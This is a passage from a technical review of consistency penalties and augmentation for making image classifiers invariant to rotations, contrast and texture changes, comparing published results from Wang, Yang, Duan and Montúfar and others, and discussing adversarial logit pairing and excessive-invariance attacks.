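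*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) starts from a similar split, in which a two-class classifier's robust error equals its clean error plus a "boundary error". The boundary error counts correctly classified inputs that a permitted change could move across the decision boundary. The margin bound replaces this count with a ratio that can be measured for each image.

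Using only the copy with the highest loss, as the 2022 theorem does, isn't enough. Take a network with three classes:

| Version of the image | True class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| First transformation | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Second transformation | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The first transformation gives the true class its lowest probability, but the output moves by only 0.04 and the label stays the same. The second moves the output by 0.40 and changes the label. A guarantee therefore has to use the largest movement over the whole set of transformations. If the set is a short list, one can also measure the robust error directly by trying every transformation, and the bound is then mainly useful for explaining why a penalty should help.

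### Training on two extreme transformations

Searching a large or infinite transformation set at every training step is expensive. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a lemma that uses only two vertex transformations, $a^+$ and $a^-$, such as rotations of 60 and 0 degrees. It bounds the robust error by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left( \text{training error under } a^+ + \text{training error under } a^- \right) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(a^+(x_i)) - f(a^-(x_i)) \rVert_1 + \phi$$

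The added premise is that no two transformations in the set give output distributions farther apart, in Wasserstein-1 distance, than the vertices do. The lemma has the same problems as the theorem. Also, the robust error depends on the worst transformation for each image, which the premise, like the invariance score, doesn't account for.

Suppose a two-class network sees two images of the same digit. It gives the true class a probability of 0.6 at every angle, except for the first image at 30 degrees and the second at 60 degrees, where the probability is 0.4. The output distributions at 0 and 60 degrees are 0.2 apart, and no other pair of angles gives a larger distance, so the premise holds. But the network misclassifies each image at some angle, so the robust error is 100%. The average training error at the vertices is 25% and the summed paired distance is 0.4, which total only 0.65.

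A stricter premise would work. If every image's output moves farthest at the 60-degree vertex, the margin bound needs only the copies at 60 degrees. Whether this is plausible depends on the network, and training on the vertices can make it false. The 2020 tests of ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 show the pattern, with accuracy in per cent at each angle:

| Training | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
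| No rotation augmentation | 83.6 | 69.4 | 45.6 | 32.8 | 25.8 |
| Vertices, no penalty | 81.2 | 69.3 | 59.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| Vertices, with penalty | 84.9 | 79.0 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| All five angles, with penalty | 87.1 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.2 |

Accuracy was lowest at 60 degrees before training on rotations, and at 30 degrees after training on 0 and 60. Accuracy doesn't directly measure how far the outputs moved, but the dip at 30 degrees suggests that the vertices, 0 and 60 degrees, were no longer the extremes. The penalty made the dip smaller but didn't remove it.

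Choosing the vertices can also be hard when the transformations have no natural order. For changes in contrast, Wang and colleagues chose the original image and its full-strength negative as the vertices. But when they searched for the version with the highest loss on CIFAR-10, they mostly found images with their pixel values divided by four.

They defend the premise with results from six settings. In four of them, vertex training with a penalty had higher robust accuracy than worst-case augmentation without one. That comparison changes both the training method and the penalty, so the penalty alone could explain the advantage. When both methods used the penalty, worst-case augmentation, which searches the whole set, did better in at least five of the six settings.

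### Penalties, augmentation and built-in invariance

Researchers have also studied theoretically what a penalty adds to augmentation, rather than bounding the robust error by the penalty. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) divides all images into separate groups, each containing an image and its transformed versions. It proves that, with unlimited data, every classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss is invariant within each group, provided the network can represent every invariant function.

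If a classifier gives different outputs within a group of images, we can pick any one of them and use it for the whole group. For each label, the loss of that output can't exceed the largest loss in the group, so the worst-case loss doesn't rise. If the label probabilities are also the same for every image in a group, the most robust classifier also has the lowest ordinary loss. These results concern exact invariance, so they don't show how much robustness a penalty of 0.01 provides.

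*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) compares a penalty with augmentation and with an architecture that is invariant by design. The networks multiply the input by several matrices in a row, with a narrow layer that limits the rank of the product, and are trained on squared error. Augmentation with every member of a group of transformations, such as all four quarter-turns, has the same best solution as the invariant architecture. A penalty reaches that solution only as its weight goes to infinity.

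Suppose a model has one weight $w$, and that $w = 1$ fits the data best but invariance requires $w = 0$. Minimising $(w-1)^2 + \lambda w^2$ gives $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.1 for $\lambda = 9$ and 0.01 for $\lambda = 99$, but is never 0 for finite $\lambda$. The model's output therefore still changes somewhat when the input is transformed, and whether this changes any predicted labels depends on the margin.

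Duan and Montúfar also report that a penalty adds critical points, where the gradient is 0 and training can slow down. All of them except the best solution are saddle points, so none is a false minimum. Their printed count of critical points is right only if the network has at least as many outputs as the data have invariant directions. Their MNIST test had 9 outputs, 49 invariant directions and a maximum rank of 5, so each method has $\binom{9}{5} = 126$ critical points and the penalty adds none. They caution that the three methods generally no longer agree for more complicated networks or other losses.

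Their result describes how well each method can fit the training data. For new data, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, bound the gap between the loss on new untransformed images and the loss on the augmented training set. The bound has three parts:

- the KL divergence between the original and augmented data
- the information that the trained weights contain about the training images
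- the information that they contain about which transformations training happened to draw

The first part can be large. With five equally likely rotations and no overlap between rotated and upright digits, the divergence is $\log 5$, which adds 0.90 to the bound on an error rate. This part disappears if the new images are rotated in the same way, and the third disappears if training uses every transformation in the set. The remaining terms bound the average error over the five angles. The robust error can be up to five times that average, because an image that fails at only one angle counts as a fifth of an error in the average.

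Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compare a penalty with plain augmentation when both use the same copies. In linear regression with $d$ features, $N$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess errors are

$$\frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} \;\text{ with exact consistency,} \qquad \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N} \;\text{ with plain augmentation.}$$

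Here $d_{\text{aug}}$ is the number of directions that the transformations change, and $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$. With 30 features, 50 examples, a variance of 1 and 25 changed directions, consistency gives an error of 0.1, while plain augmentation gives an error between 0.1 and 0.6.

A single irrelevant feature $x$ is enough to show the difference between plain augmentation and exact consistency. If each copy doubles $x$ but keeps the label, plain augmentation shrinks the feature's estimated weight to 60% of its original value. Exact consistency requires $wx = 2wx$ for every example, so the weight must be 0. If the copies flip the sign of $x$ instead, plain augmentation also gives a weight of 0, because each copy cancels its original. Sign flips form a group, as in Duan and Montúfar's result, but doubling alone does not.

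The theory predicts that a penalty helps most when there are few copies of each image. In tests on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labelled images, the penalty raised accuracy on ordinary test images from 67.9% to 70.1% with one copy per image, and from 69.3% to 70.3% with fifteen. These results support the claim about learning from limited data, but they don't measure accuracy on transformed images.

For classification with deep networks, Yang, Dong and colleagues need stronger conditions. Two images are neighbours if they share a possible transformed copy, and any small group of images within a class must have neighbours in the rest of that class. If a classifier rarely changes its label between neighbours, its mistakes then can't be confined to a small part of a class, so a few labelled examples are enough to reveal them. To ensure that labels rarely change between neighbours on new images, the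 proof requires the predictions to agree on the training copies and to stay consistent when the network's parameters change slightly. The second requirement is another kind of margin.

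## Which penalty works best in experiments?

The experiments mostly favour paired penalties, which compare each image with its own transformed copy. Wang and colleagues ran a broad comparison in 2022 and recommended the squared $\ell_2$ distance between logits. Their results support adding a paired penalty to plain augmentation, but the best few penalties performed almost equally well. The comparisons below date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards, so they are better read as history than as a ranking for today's models.

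### Six penalties on digits and photographs

Wang and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using three sets of transformations. The rotations and contrast changes are the ones described earlier. The texture changes remove fine detail from an image. A Fourier transform splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, and the program discards everything finer than a cut-off, at four levels of severity. They trained each network on only the original images and one extreme copy of each, such as the 60-degree rotation, and tested it on the whole set of transformations.

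The penalties give very different numbers for the same change. The last column uses the rotated 1 from the first section, whose logits went from 4, 1, 0 to 2, 1.5, 0.

| Penalty | What it measures | Value for the rotated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Sum of absolute differences between logits | 2.5 |
| Squared $\ell_2$ | Sum of squared differences between logits | 4.25 |
| Cosine | Similarity in direction, ignoring length | 0.92 (1 is perfect) |
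| KL | KL divergence between the softmax outputs | 0.34 |
| Critic | Estimated Wasserstein-1 distance between originals and copies | Needs a batch |
| Discriminator | How well a small network tells copies from originals | Needs a batch |

The critic and the discriminator (a one-layer network taken from GANs) use information about which outputs come from copies, but not about which original each copy came from.

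The penalties have different scales, so each needs its own weight. Wang and colleagues tried eight weights between $10^{-7}$ and 1, trained with three random seeds, and reported the weight with the highest robust accuracy. They mention no validation set, and the standard splits of MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain only training and test images. If they chose the weights on the test images, the penalties had an advantage over plain augmentation, because each penalty was reported at the best of eight settings and plain augmentation had only one.

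Robust accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training | MNIST texture | MNIST rotation | MNIST contrast | CIFAR-10 texture | CIFAR-10 rotation | CIFAR-10 contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 98.3 | 28.9 | 26.0 | 38.3 | 15.3 | 54.5 |
| Plain augmentation | 99.0 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 76.5 | 49.0 | 77.7 |
| $\ell_1$ | 99.0 | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.1 | 50.7 | 83.1 |
| Squared $\ell_2$ | 99.0 | 95.1 | 97.4 | 79.4 | 51.1 | 83.4 |
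| Cosine | 99.1 | 93.5 | 97.9 | 76.8 | 47.0 | 80.7 |
| KL | 68.7 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 75.6 | 46.6 | 79.5 |
| Critic | 98.4 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 76.8 | 49.4 | 82.8 |
| Discriminator | 98.8 | 93.2 | 97.7 | 77.3 | 47.7 | 80.8 |

The squared $\ell_2$ penalty has the highest robust accuracy in all three CIFAR-10 tests, and the $\ell_1$ penalty is never more than 0.6 points behind. Most of the improvement comes from augmentation, and the squared $\ell_2$ penalty adds an average of 2.4 points on top of that.

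The scores on the nearest-neighbour invariance test, which counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours are its own copies, are less orderly:

| Training | MNIST texture | MNIST rotation | MNIST contrast | CIFAR-10 texture | CIFAR-10 rotation | CIFAR-10 contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain augmentation | 99.2 | 58.3 | 37.5 | 94.1 | 54.6 | 67.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | 100 | 66.0 | 41.4 | 100 | 40.7 | 69.8 |
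| Squared $\ell_2$ | 100 | 65.4 | 41.3 | 100 | 55.2 | 71.3 |
| Cosine | 99.0 | 29.1 | 26.3 | 94.2 | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| KL | 76.0 | 71.9 | 40.3 | 96.7 | 55.5 | 73.0 |
| Critic | 60.7 | 48.7 | 28.4 | 93.4 | 55.7 | 74.6 |
| Discriminator | 35.0 | 39.3 | 20.0 | 95.4 | 54.5 | 66.6 |

The preference for squared $\ell_2$ over $\ell_1$ rests largely on one result, CIFAR-10 rotation, where squared $\ell_2$ scores 55.2 and $\ell_1$ scores 40.7. The cosine penalty may score low on MNIST because it ignores the scale of the logits. Logits of 4, 1, 0 and 8, 2, 0 point in the same direction, so the penalty between them is zero, but their softmax outputs, which the invariance test compares, are 0.12 apart in $\ell_1$ distance.

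The critic does badly on MNIST and well on CIFAR-10. Its lead over squared $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10 contrast, 74.6 to 71.3, is too small to mean much with three seeds and spreads of 0.8 and 2.3 points. The difference is clearer in the rotation test, where accuracy on upright photographs is 87.5% with the critic and 78.1% with squared $\ell_2$, though robust accuracy is 1.7 points higher with squared $\ell_2$. Someone whose photographs are mostly upright would choose the network trained with the critic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no penalty wins everywhere and that the critic did well on rotation, but they don't include this qualification in their recommendation.

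The KL penalty's 68.7% on MNIST texture is an average of very unequal runs, with a spread of 41 points. One KL run in the 2020 preprint by Wang and colleagues scored exactly 9.80% on every accuracy measure, which is the score a network gets by labeling every digit 0, since 980 of MNIST's 10,000 test images are zeros. Two runs at about 98% and one at 9.8% would give both the average and the spread. Likewise, two perfect runs and one at 28, the preprint's invariance score for its failed run, would give the KL penalty's invariance score of 76.0 and its spread of 34. So the KL penalty probably scored close to the $\ell_1$ and squared $\ell_2$ penalties whenever training worked, and a numerical fault could explain the failed run.

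### The Wasserstein distance or only its critic?

Wang and colleagues blamed the critic's results on the difficulty of computing the Wasserstein distance. Their experiment can't confirm this because they never computed the distance exactly. They tested one way of estimating it, borrowed from Wasserstein GANs, whose critics are known to estimate it badly.

Some of the poor results look like unstable training. The critic's 87.2% on MNIST contrast has a spread of 9.6 points, which fits two runs near 94% and one at 73.6%, the figure in the preprint. The search over weights makes the low score more suspicious, because with a small enough weight any penalty reduces to plain augmentation, which scored 95.4%. A method that keeps its best weight should therefore not finish eight points lower, even if the distance makes a poor penalty.

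The low invariance scores on MNIST are harder to dismiss. In all three tests the critic penalty scored below plain augmentation, and the discriminator penalty scored lower still, although its robust accuracy on contrast was 97.7%. Matching images with transformed versions of other images in the same class would produce this combination. A badly trained critic or crowding among images of the same class could also produce it. Both penalties ignore which transformed image came from which original, and both depend on a second network, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

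The CIFAR-10 results don't settle the matter either, because they changed between the two versions of the paper. The 2020 runs left out batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's internal values, and the usual CIFAR-10 augmentation. Accuracy without any added transformations was 70.1% in 2020 and 88.5% in 2022. For rotation, the results were:

| Penalty | Robust accuracy, 2020 | Invariance, 2020 | Robust accuracy, 2022 | Invariance, 2022 |
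|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 61.7 | 49.0 | 54.6 |
| Squared $\ell_2$ | 51.7 | 85.2 | 51.1 | 55.2 |
| Critic | 42.3 | 60.7 | 49.4 | 55.7 |

Squared $\ell_2$ led the critic by 24.5 points of invariance in the 2020 version and trailed it by half a point in the 2022 version, so the training recipe evidently mattered more than the penalty. On MNIST, the critic scored below squared $\ell_2$ in both versions, but the second result adds little evidence. The MNIST figures for plain augmentation and squared $\ell_2$ are nearly identical across the two versions, which probably share some runs.

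Exact matching is fast enough for batches of 128, so one could train the same network with a paired penalty, an exact Wasserstein penalty and a Wasserstein penalty estimated by a critic. If the exact penalty did as well as the paired one, the critic would be the cause of the worse results, and if it did as badly as the critic's estimate, the cause would be the distance itself. The closest existing experiment is the 2025 work by Eikenberry and colleagues, which used slicing instead of a critic. Their Wasserstein correlation came second to a plain squared error, but the two losses differed in more than the distance.

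### Logits or probabilities, squares or absolute values

The theorem in both versions concerns the $\ell_1$ distance between softmax outputs, but Wang and colleagues recommend the squared $\ell_2$ distance between logits because they expect its gradients to work better. For two logits $u_j$ and $v_j$, the squared penalty has a gradient of $2(u_j - v_j)$, which shrinks as the logits get closer, unlike the $\ell_1$ gradient. Softmax can also turn different logits into nearly the same probabilities. Logits of 14, 1, 0 and 10, 1, 0 both give the first class a probability above 99.9%, so a penalty on the probabilities would be close to zero.

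The 2020 preprint tested all four combinations with fixed copies. Robust accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Test | Logits, squared $\ell_2$ | Logits, $\ell_1$ | Softmax, squared $\ell_2$ | Softmax, $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST texture | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| MNIST rotation | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| MNIST contrast | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 texture | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 63.2 |
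| CIFAR-10 rotation | 51.7 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 68.7 | 71.0 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| Average | 79.2 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 78.6 |

The penalties' averages lie within 0.6 points of each other. Squaring helped on CIFAR-10 rotation, and absolute differences helped on CIFAR-10 contrast. The 2022 paper reports that penalties on softmax outputs were "substantially worse" but gives no numbers. That may be true of the 2022 runs, but the 2020 runs don't show it. Penalizing logits is a reasonable default, though the evidence for it is weak.

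### Training on the hardest copy

Wang and colleagues' main recommendation combines the squared $\ell_2$ penalty with worst-case augmentation:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$.
2. Apply every transformation in the set to every image, and compute the classification loss for each copy.
3. For each image, keep the copy with the highest loss.
4. Compute the logits $u_i$ for the original and $v_i$ for that copy.
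5. Update the network's weights to reduce

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(u_i, y_i) + \ell(v_i, y_i) + \lambda \lVert u_i - v_i \rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

6. Return to step 1 with the next batch.

Dropping the term $\ell(v_i, y_i)$ gives a version closer to their theorem, which adds the penalty to the error on the originals alone. If the original has the highest loss, $u_i$ equals $v_i$ and the penalty for that image is 0. The weight $\lambda$ should come from a search on images outside the training and test sets.

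The search in step 2 requires only forward passes, which limits the time it adds. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, training on an original and one copy takes as long as six forward passes. Searching five rotations adds five more, so training with the search takes a little under twice as long.

*AlignReg* is a small software package for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Version 1.0.1 is available on PyPI, and users can add it to their own training code, but the scripts for reproducing the published results are available only on request.

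The 2020 preprint measured what the worst-case search and the penalty each add. On MNIST texture changes, all four methods reached about 99%. Robust accuracy on the other tests was:

| Test | Fixed copy, no penalty | Fixed copy, penalty | Worst-case copy, no penalty | Worst-case copy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST rotation | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 98.8 |
| MNIST contrast | 95.4 | 97.4 | 80.8 | 98.9 |
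| CIFAR-10 texture | 59.5 | 62.6 | 58.1 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-10 rotation | 44.0 | 51.7 | 60.1 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 63.7 | 63.3 or 68.7 | 67.1 | 63.3 |

The combination did best everywhere except on CIFAR-10 contrast, where the search kept choosing the faintest images. It raised the invariance score on MNIST rotation from 65.4 to 92.9. The preprint gives two different figures for the fixed copy with a penalty on CIFAR-10 contrast.

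Worst-case training's gain over fixed copies could come from searching for hard copies, from training on more angles, or both. It trains on all five angles in the test, while fixed-copy training uses only two. Training a network with the penalty on random angles from the same set would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this.

### Published figures to disregard

Some of the results in these papers can't be right. In the 2022 paper's table of CIFAR-100 accuracy for three sizes of ResNet, every entry for the fixed-copy method is 100. These entries are probably placeholders, since the networks' ordinary accuracy was between 75.6% and 77.8%. The same table shows gains of 0.8 to 1.6 points from worst-case training, which need confirmation from another source.

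In the 2020 preprint, the KL penalty has a higher robust accuracy (58.5%) than ordinary accuracy (42.4%) on CIFAR-10 rotation. This is impossible if the transformation set includes "no change".

The ImageNet-C results matter more, because they are the basis for a claim to beat AugMix. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Its usual score, the mean corruption error, compares a network's errors with those of an older network, and lower is better. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2020, blends several random augmentations into each copy of a training image. Its consistency penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the network's outputs for the original and two copies. This is the same calculation as Kvinge and colleagues' deviation from the average output, used for training instead of measurement. AugMix scored 68.4,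 compared with 80.6 for standard training.

The preprint's summary and detailed tables disagree on whether the penalty helps worst-case training. The summary table gives 64.6 with the penalty and 74.8 without it (lower is better), so the penalty helps and beats AugMix. The detailed table gives 73.9 with the penalty and 64.6 without it, so the penalty hurts and loses to AugMix. The 2022 paper repeats the 64.6 with the penalty and omits the method without a penalty. Even a correct figure wouldn't show whether this penalty is better than AugMix's, because AugMix also uses different copies.

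The results on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, are the same in both versions. Networks trained on photographs with fixed copies labelled 13.6% of the drawings correctly without the penalty and 14.1% with it. Networks trained with worst-case copies labelled 14.3% correctly without the penalty and 14.9% with it. A method from the same research group, listed only in the 2022 table, reached 16.1%.

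### Independent tests with rotations and shifts

In their 2019 paper on worst-case transformations, Yang and colleagues supplied the comparison with random copies. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. To measure robust accuracy, they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on every test image. Their "worst of ten" method draws ten random combinations for each training image and keeps the most harmful. Each figure is an average over five runs:

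| Training copy | Penalty | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | SVHN accuracy | SVHN robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Random | Squared $\ell_2$ | 88.8 | 71.5 | 96.1 | 90.5 |
| Random | KL | 89.5 | 73.2 | 96.2 | 90.9 |
| Worst of ten | None | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Worst of ten | Squared $\ell_2$ | 90.5 | 77.1 | 96.5 | 92.6 |
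| Worst of ten | KL | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

With random copies, a penalty raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 to 15 points. This did at least as well as a search without a penalty and needed far less computation. Combining the penalty with the search added another four to six points. Drawing twenty candidates instead of ten added less than one point.

Yang and colleagues chose the penalties' weights by robust accuracy on the test set, which biases the results in the penalties' favor. But they also found that a wide range of weights beat training without a penalty, so the choice of weights is unlikely to explain a gain of 13 points. That gain is much larger than the two points that Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 rotation in 2022. One likely reason is that random copies cover the whole range of the test, while a copy rotated by a fixed 60 degrees gives the classifier little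 information about 30-degree rotations.

The two groups' results also conflict on KL. It beat squared $\ell_2$ by 0.4 to 1.9 points in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests but did worse on every transformation in Wang and colleagues' tests, though with spreads of up to 4.5 points on rotation. Yang and colleagues suggest that KL is the stricter penalty because it is never smaller than the squared $\ell_2$ distance between two sets of probabilities. However, their squared $\ell_2$ penalty compares logits, and the inequality doesn't hold for those. For the rotated 1, the KL divergence is 0.34, while the squared distance between logits is 4.25.

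A network with built-in equivariance, trained with random rotations, reached a robust accuracy of 71.6% on CIFAR-10 and 84.9% on SVHN, both lower than an ordinary network achieved with the KL penalty on random copies. This doesn't show that built-in invariance is worse in general, because the network's symmetries were quarter-turns, reflections and shifts, and the test rotations were all smaller than a quarter-turn.

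### Penalties under adversarial attack

Adversarial attacks are a harsher test of the same penalties. The attacker may change every pixel slightly, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Researchers instead follow the network's gradients to search for a harmful one. If the search fails, the network may be robust, or the search may have been too weak.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalised the distance between the logits for an image and its attacked copy. Wang and colleagues later recommended essentially the same method, but for rotations instead of pixel changes. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs from 1.5% to 27.9%. A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the attack on the released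 network for up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figure came from other, unreleased networks.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the penalty sometimes made the surface bumpier. A gradient search takes longer on such a surface, or gets stuck, even though harmful changes exist nearby. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested this more widely. Their strongest attack on MNIST used larger steps and 10,000 random starting points:

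| Training | Accuracy, default attack | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of unaltered images | 62.4 | 4.1 |
| Penalty on large logits | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training, no penalty | 95.2 | 88.0 |
| Adversarial training with pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 |

The first two methods, which don't use attacked copies, gave almost no protection. Pairing an image with its attacked copy helped, but only about as much as adversarial training, which simply trains on attacked copies. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.

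TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* introduced in 2019, resisted attacks better than logit pairing. Unlike logit pairing, it uses a cross-entropy loss to compare softmax outputs, and it looks for the copy whose output is farthest from the original's, regardless of the label. The search starts from a slightly noisy copy because the gradient at the original is zero, then takes ten steps within the permitted range. On CIFAR-10, TRADES labelled 56.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training. Extending the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the TRADES figure only to 56.4%.

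Yang and colleagues' experiments help show which of the two differences matters, at least for rotations and shifts. With the KL penalty, choosing the copy by its effect on the output rather than by its classification loss raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.2% to 77.3%. With squared $\ell_2$, the same change raised it from 75.9% to 77.1% when the classification loss used the transformed copies, but made no difference when that loss used the originals.

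A weak search can also make networks look equally robust when they aren't. When Yang and colleagues used gradients to find harmful rotations and shifts, a CIFAR-10 network trained without a penalty scored 88.8% and one trained with logit pairing scored 88.2%. When they tried all 775 combinations of rotation and shift in a grid, the scores were 64.3% and 77.7%. Even that grid misses a few failures, since a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered the scores of similar networks by another one to three points. This problem doesn't arise with a list of five angles, because all five can be tested.

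## When does more invariance make a classifier worse?

A network that gives every image the same output has a consistency penalty of 0, the lowest possible value. A penalty with too much weight can therefore pull training towards a useless solution. For a network $f$, a transformation $a$, a classification loss $\ell$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(x_i) - f(a(x_i)) \rVert^2$$

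Only the first term depends on the labels, and its influence shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

### Collapse under a heavy penalty

Suppose that 70% of the images are 1s and 30% are 7s, and the network uses a single feature. The feature is $+1$ for every upright 1, $-1$ for every upright 7, and 0 for any rotated digit. The network multiplies it by a weight $w$ and adds a constant $b$ to get a score, and a positive score means "1". Rotation moves every score by $w$, so the objective is

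$$0.7 \log\left(1 + e^{-(w+b)}\right) + 0.3 \log\left(1 + e^{-(w-b)}\right) + \lambda w^2$$

The penalty shrinks $w$ but leaves $b$ alone. The best solutions are:

| $\lambda$ | Change in score under rotation | Probability of "1" for an upright 1 | Probability of "7" for an upright 7 | Accuracy on upright images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.75 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 100% |
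| 1 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 70% |

Once $\lambda$ passes about 0.23, the network labels every digit a 1, while its scores keep getting more invariant as $\lambda$ increases further.

The collapse happens here because rotation erases the only useful feature. If the network also had a feature that rotation left unchanged, the penalty would not affect that feature's weight. Likewise, in the linear networks that Duan and Montúfar studied, the output approaches a constant as the penalty grows only if no invariant feature helps predict the label.

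Real networks can lose accuracy well before they collapse. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 10,000 digits with random quarter-turns. Adding a squared penalty on logits cut their measure of logit changes from 98.6 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 94.0% to 87.9%. With sideways shifts instead of rotations, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 93.1%. The penalised networks also became less sensitive to input changes in general, which Moskalev and colleagues call spectral decay.

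The proof of spectral decay is narrower than the name suggests. It covers a linear network with weights $W$, trained on the penalty alone, for one image $x$ and one transformation $G$. Training shrinks $W$ along the direction $x - Gx$ and leaves it unchanged in every perpendicular direction, so the network's greatest sensitivity can't rise but may stay the same. The general loss of sensitivity was found in experiments and doesn't follow from the proof.

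The accuracy loss also reflects a deliberately strong penalty, whose weight Moskalev and colleagues raised until the pixels that mattered most to a prediction were nearly the same at every angle. Penalties can also help. With the same computational budget, those that Yang and colleagues tested cut the error on the most harmful rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 images by a relative 20%. *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying* (2023) reports that the same logit penalty helped a network that takes other networks' weights as input, and that the network struggled to learn the right symmetry without it.

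### Transformations that change the label or destroy information

A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. A rotation-invariant classifier must give the 6 and its rotated copy the same output, so it can't reliably separate 6s from 9s. If rotated 6s looked exactly like 9s, it would label the same share of 6s and 9s as "6". With ten equally common digits, it could then classify at most half of the 6s and 9s correctly, which would cap its overall accuracy at 90%. When the test images are all upright, a classifier trained without the penalty avoids this loss of accuracy.

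Wang and colleagues assume that every transformation preserves the label, which holds for most digits because they limit rotations to 60 degrees. Moskalev and colleagues, Kvinge and colleagues, and Duan and Montúfar used larger rotations and left the digit 9 out of their data. This avoids label changes in the experiments, so their results can't show how a penalty behaves when a transformation changes the label.

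Other transformations keep the label but remove evidence for it. If $f(x) = f(a(x))$ for every image, the output can depend only on information that the transformation preserves. The classifier then can't be more accurate on the originals than the best possible classifier is on the degraded copies. The texture changes are an example, because they discard fine detail. In the 2020 experiments by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs was 70.1% after training without the degraded copies and 66.0% after training with them. Adding a penalty left it almost unchanged, at 65.7%. Robust accuracy, meanwhile, nearly doubled.

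Extreme contrast reduction is a less clear case. On CIFAR-10 contrast, worst-case augmentation with a penalty had a nearest-neighbour invariance score of only 37.4%, compared with 47.9% without the penalty and 53.5% for a penalty with fixed copies. Wang and colleagues suspected that the versions with pixel values divided by four were the cause. The search for the highest loss chose the milder versions, divided by two, only 10% to 15% as often as these, so the network rarely trained on the milder ones. For rotation and texture, the search chose all the versions about equally often.

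Dividing pixel values by four is reversible, however, unless the software rounds the result, so the information is mostly still there. The same method with the same six versions reached an invariance score of 88.9% on MNIST, so faint images evidently cause trouble only when they are much harder to classify than the rest. The 2020 networks also lacked batch normalisation, which might have helped. Repeating the run without the two faintest versions would directly test whether faint images caused the trouble.

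### Changing the true class without changing the output

Most attacks on classifiers make a small change to the input that alters the predicted label but not the true class. Excessive invariance allows the reverse. For example, someone could alter a 3 on a form so that people read it as a 5 but the software still records a 3.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built such images with an invertible network. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the image. The first few numbers are the logits, and classification ignores the rest. The attack has three steps:

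1. Compute the list for image A and keep its logits.
2. Compute the list for image B and keep everything except the logits.
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards.

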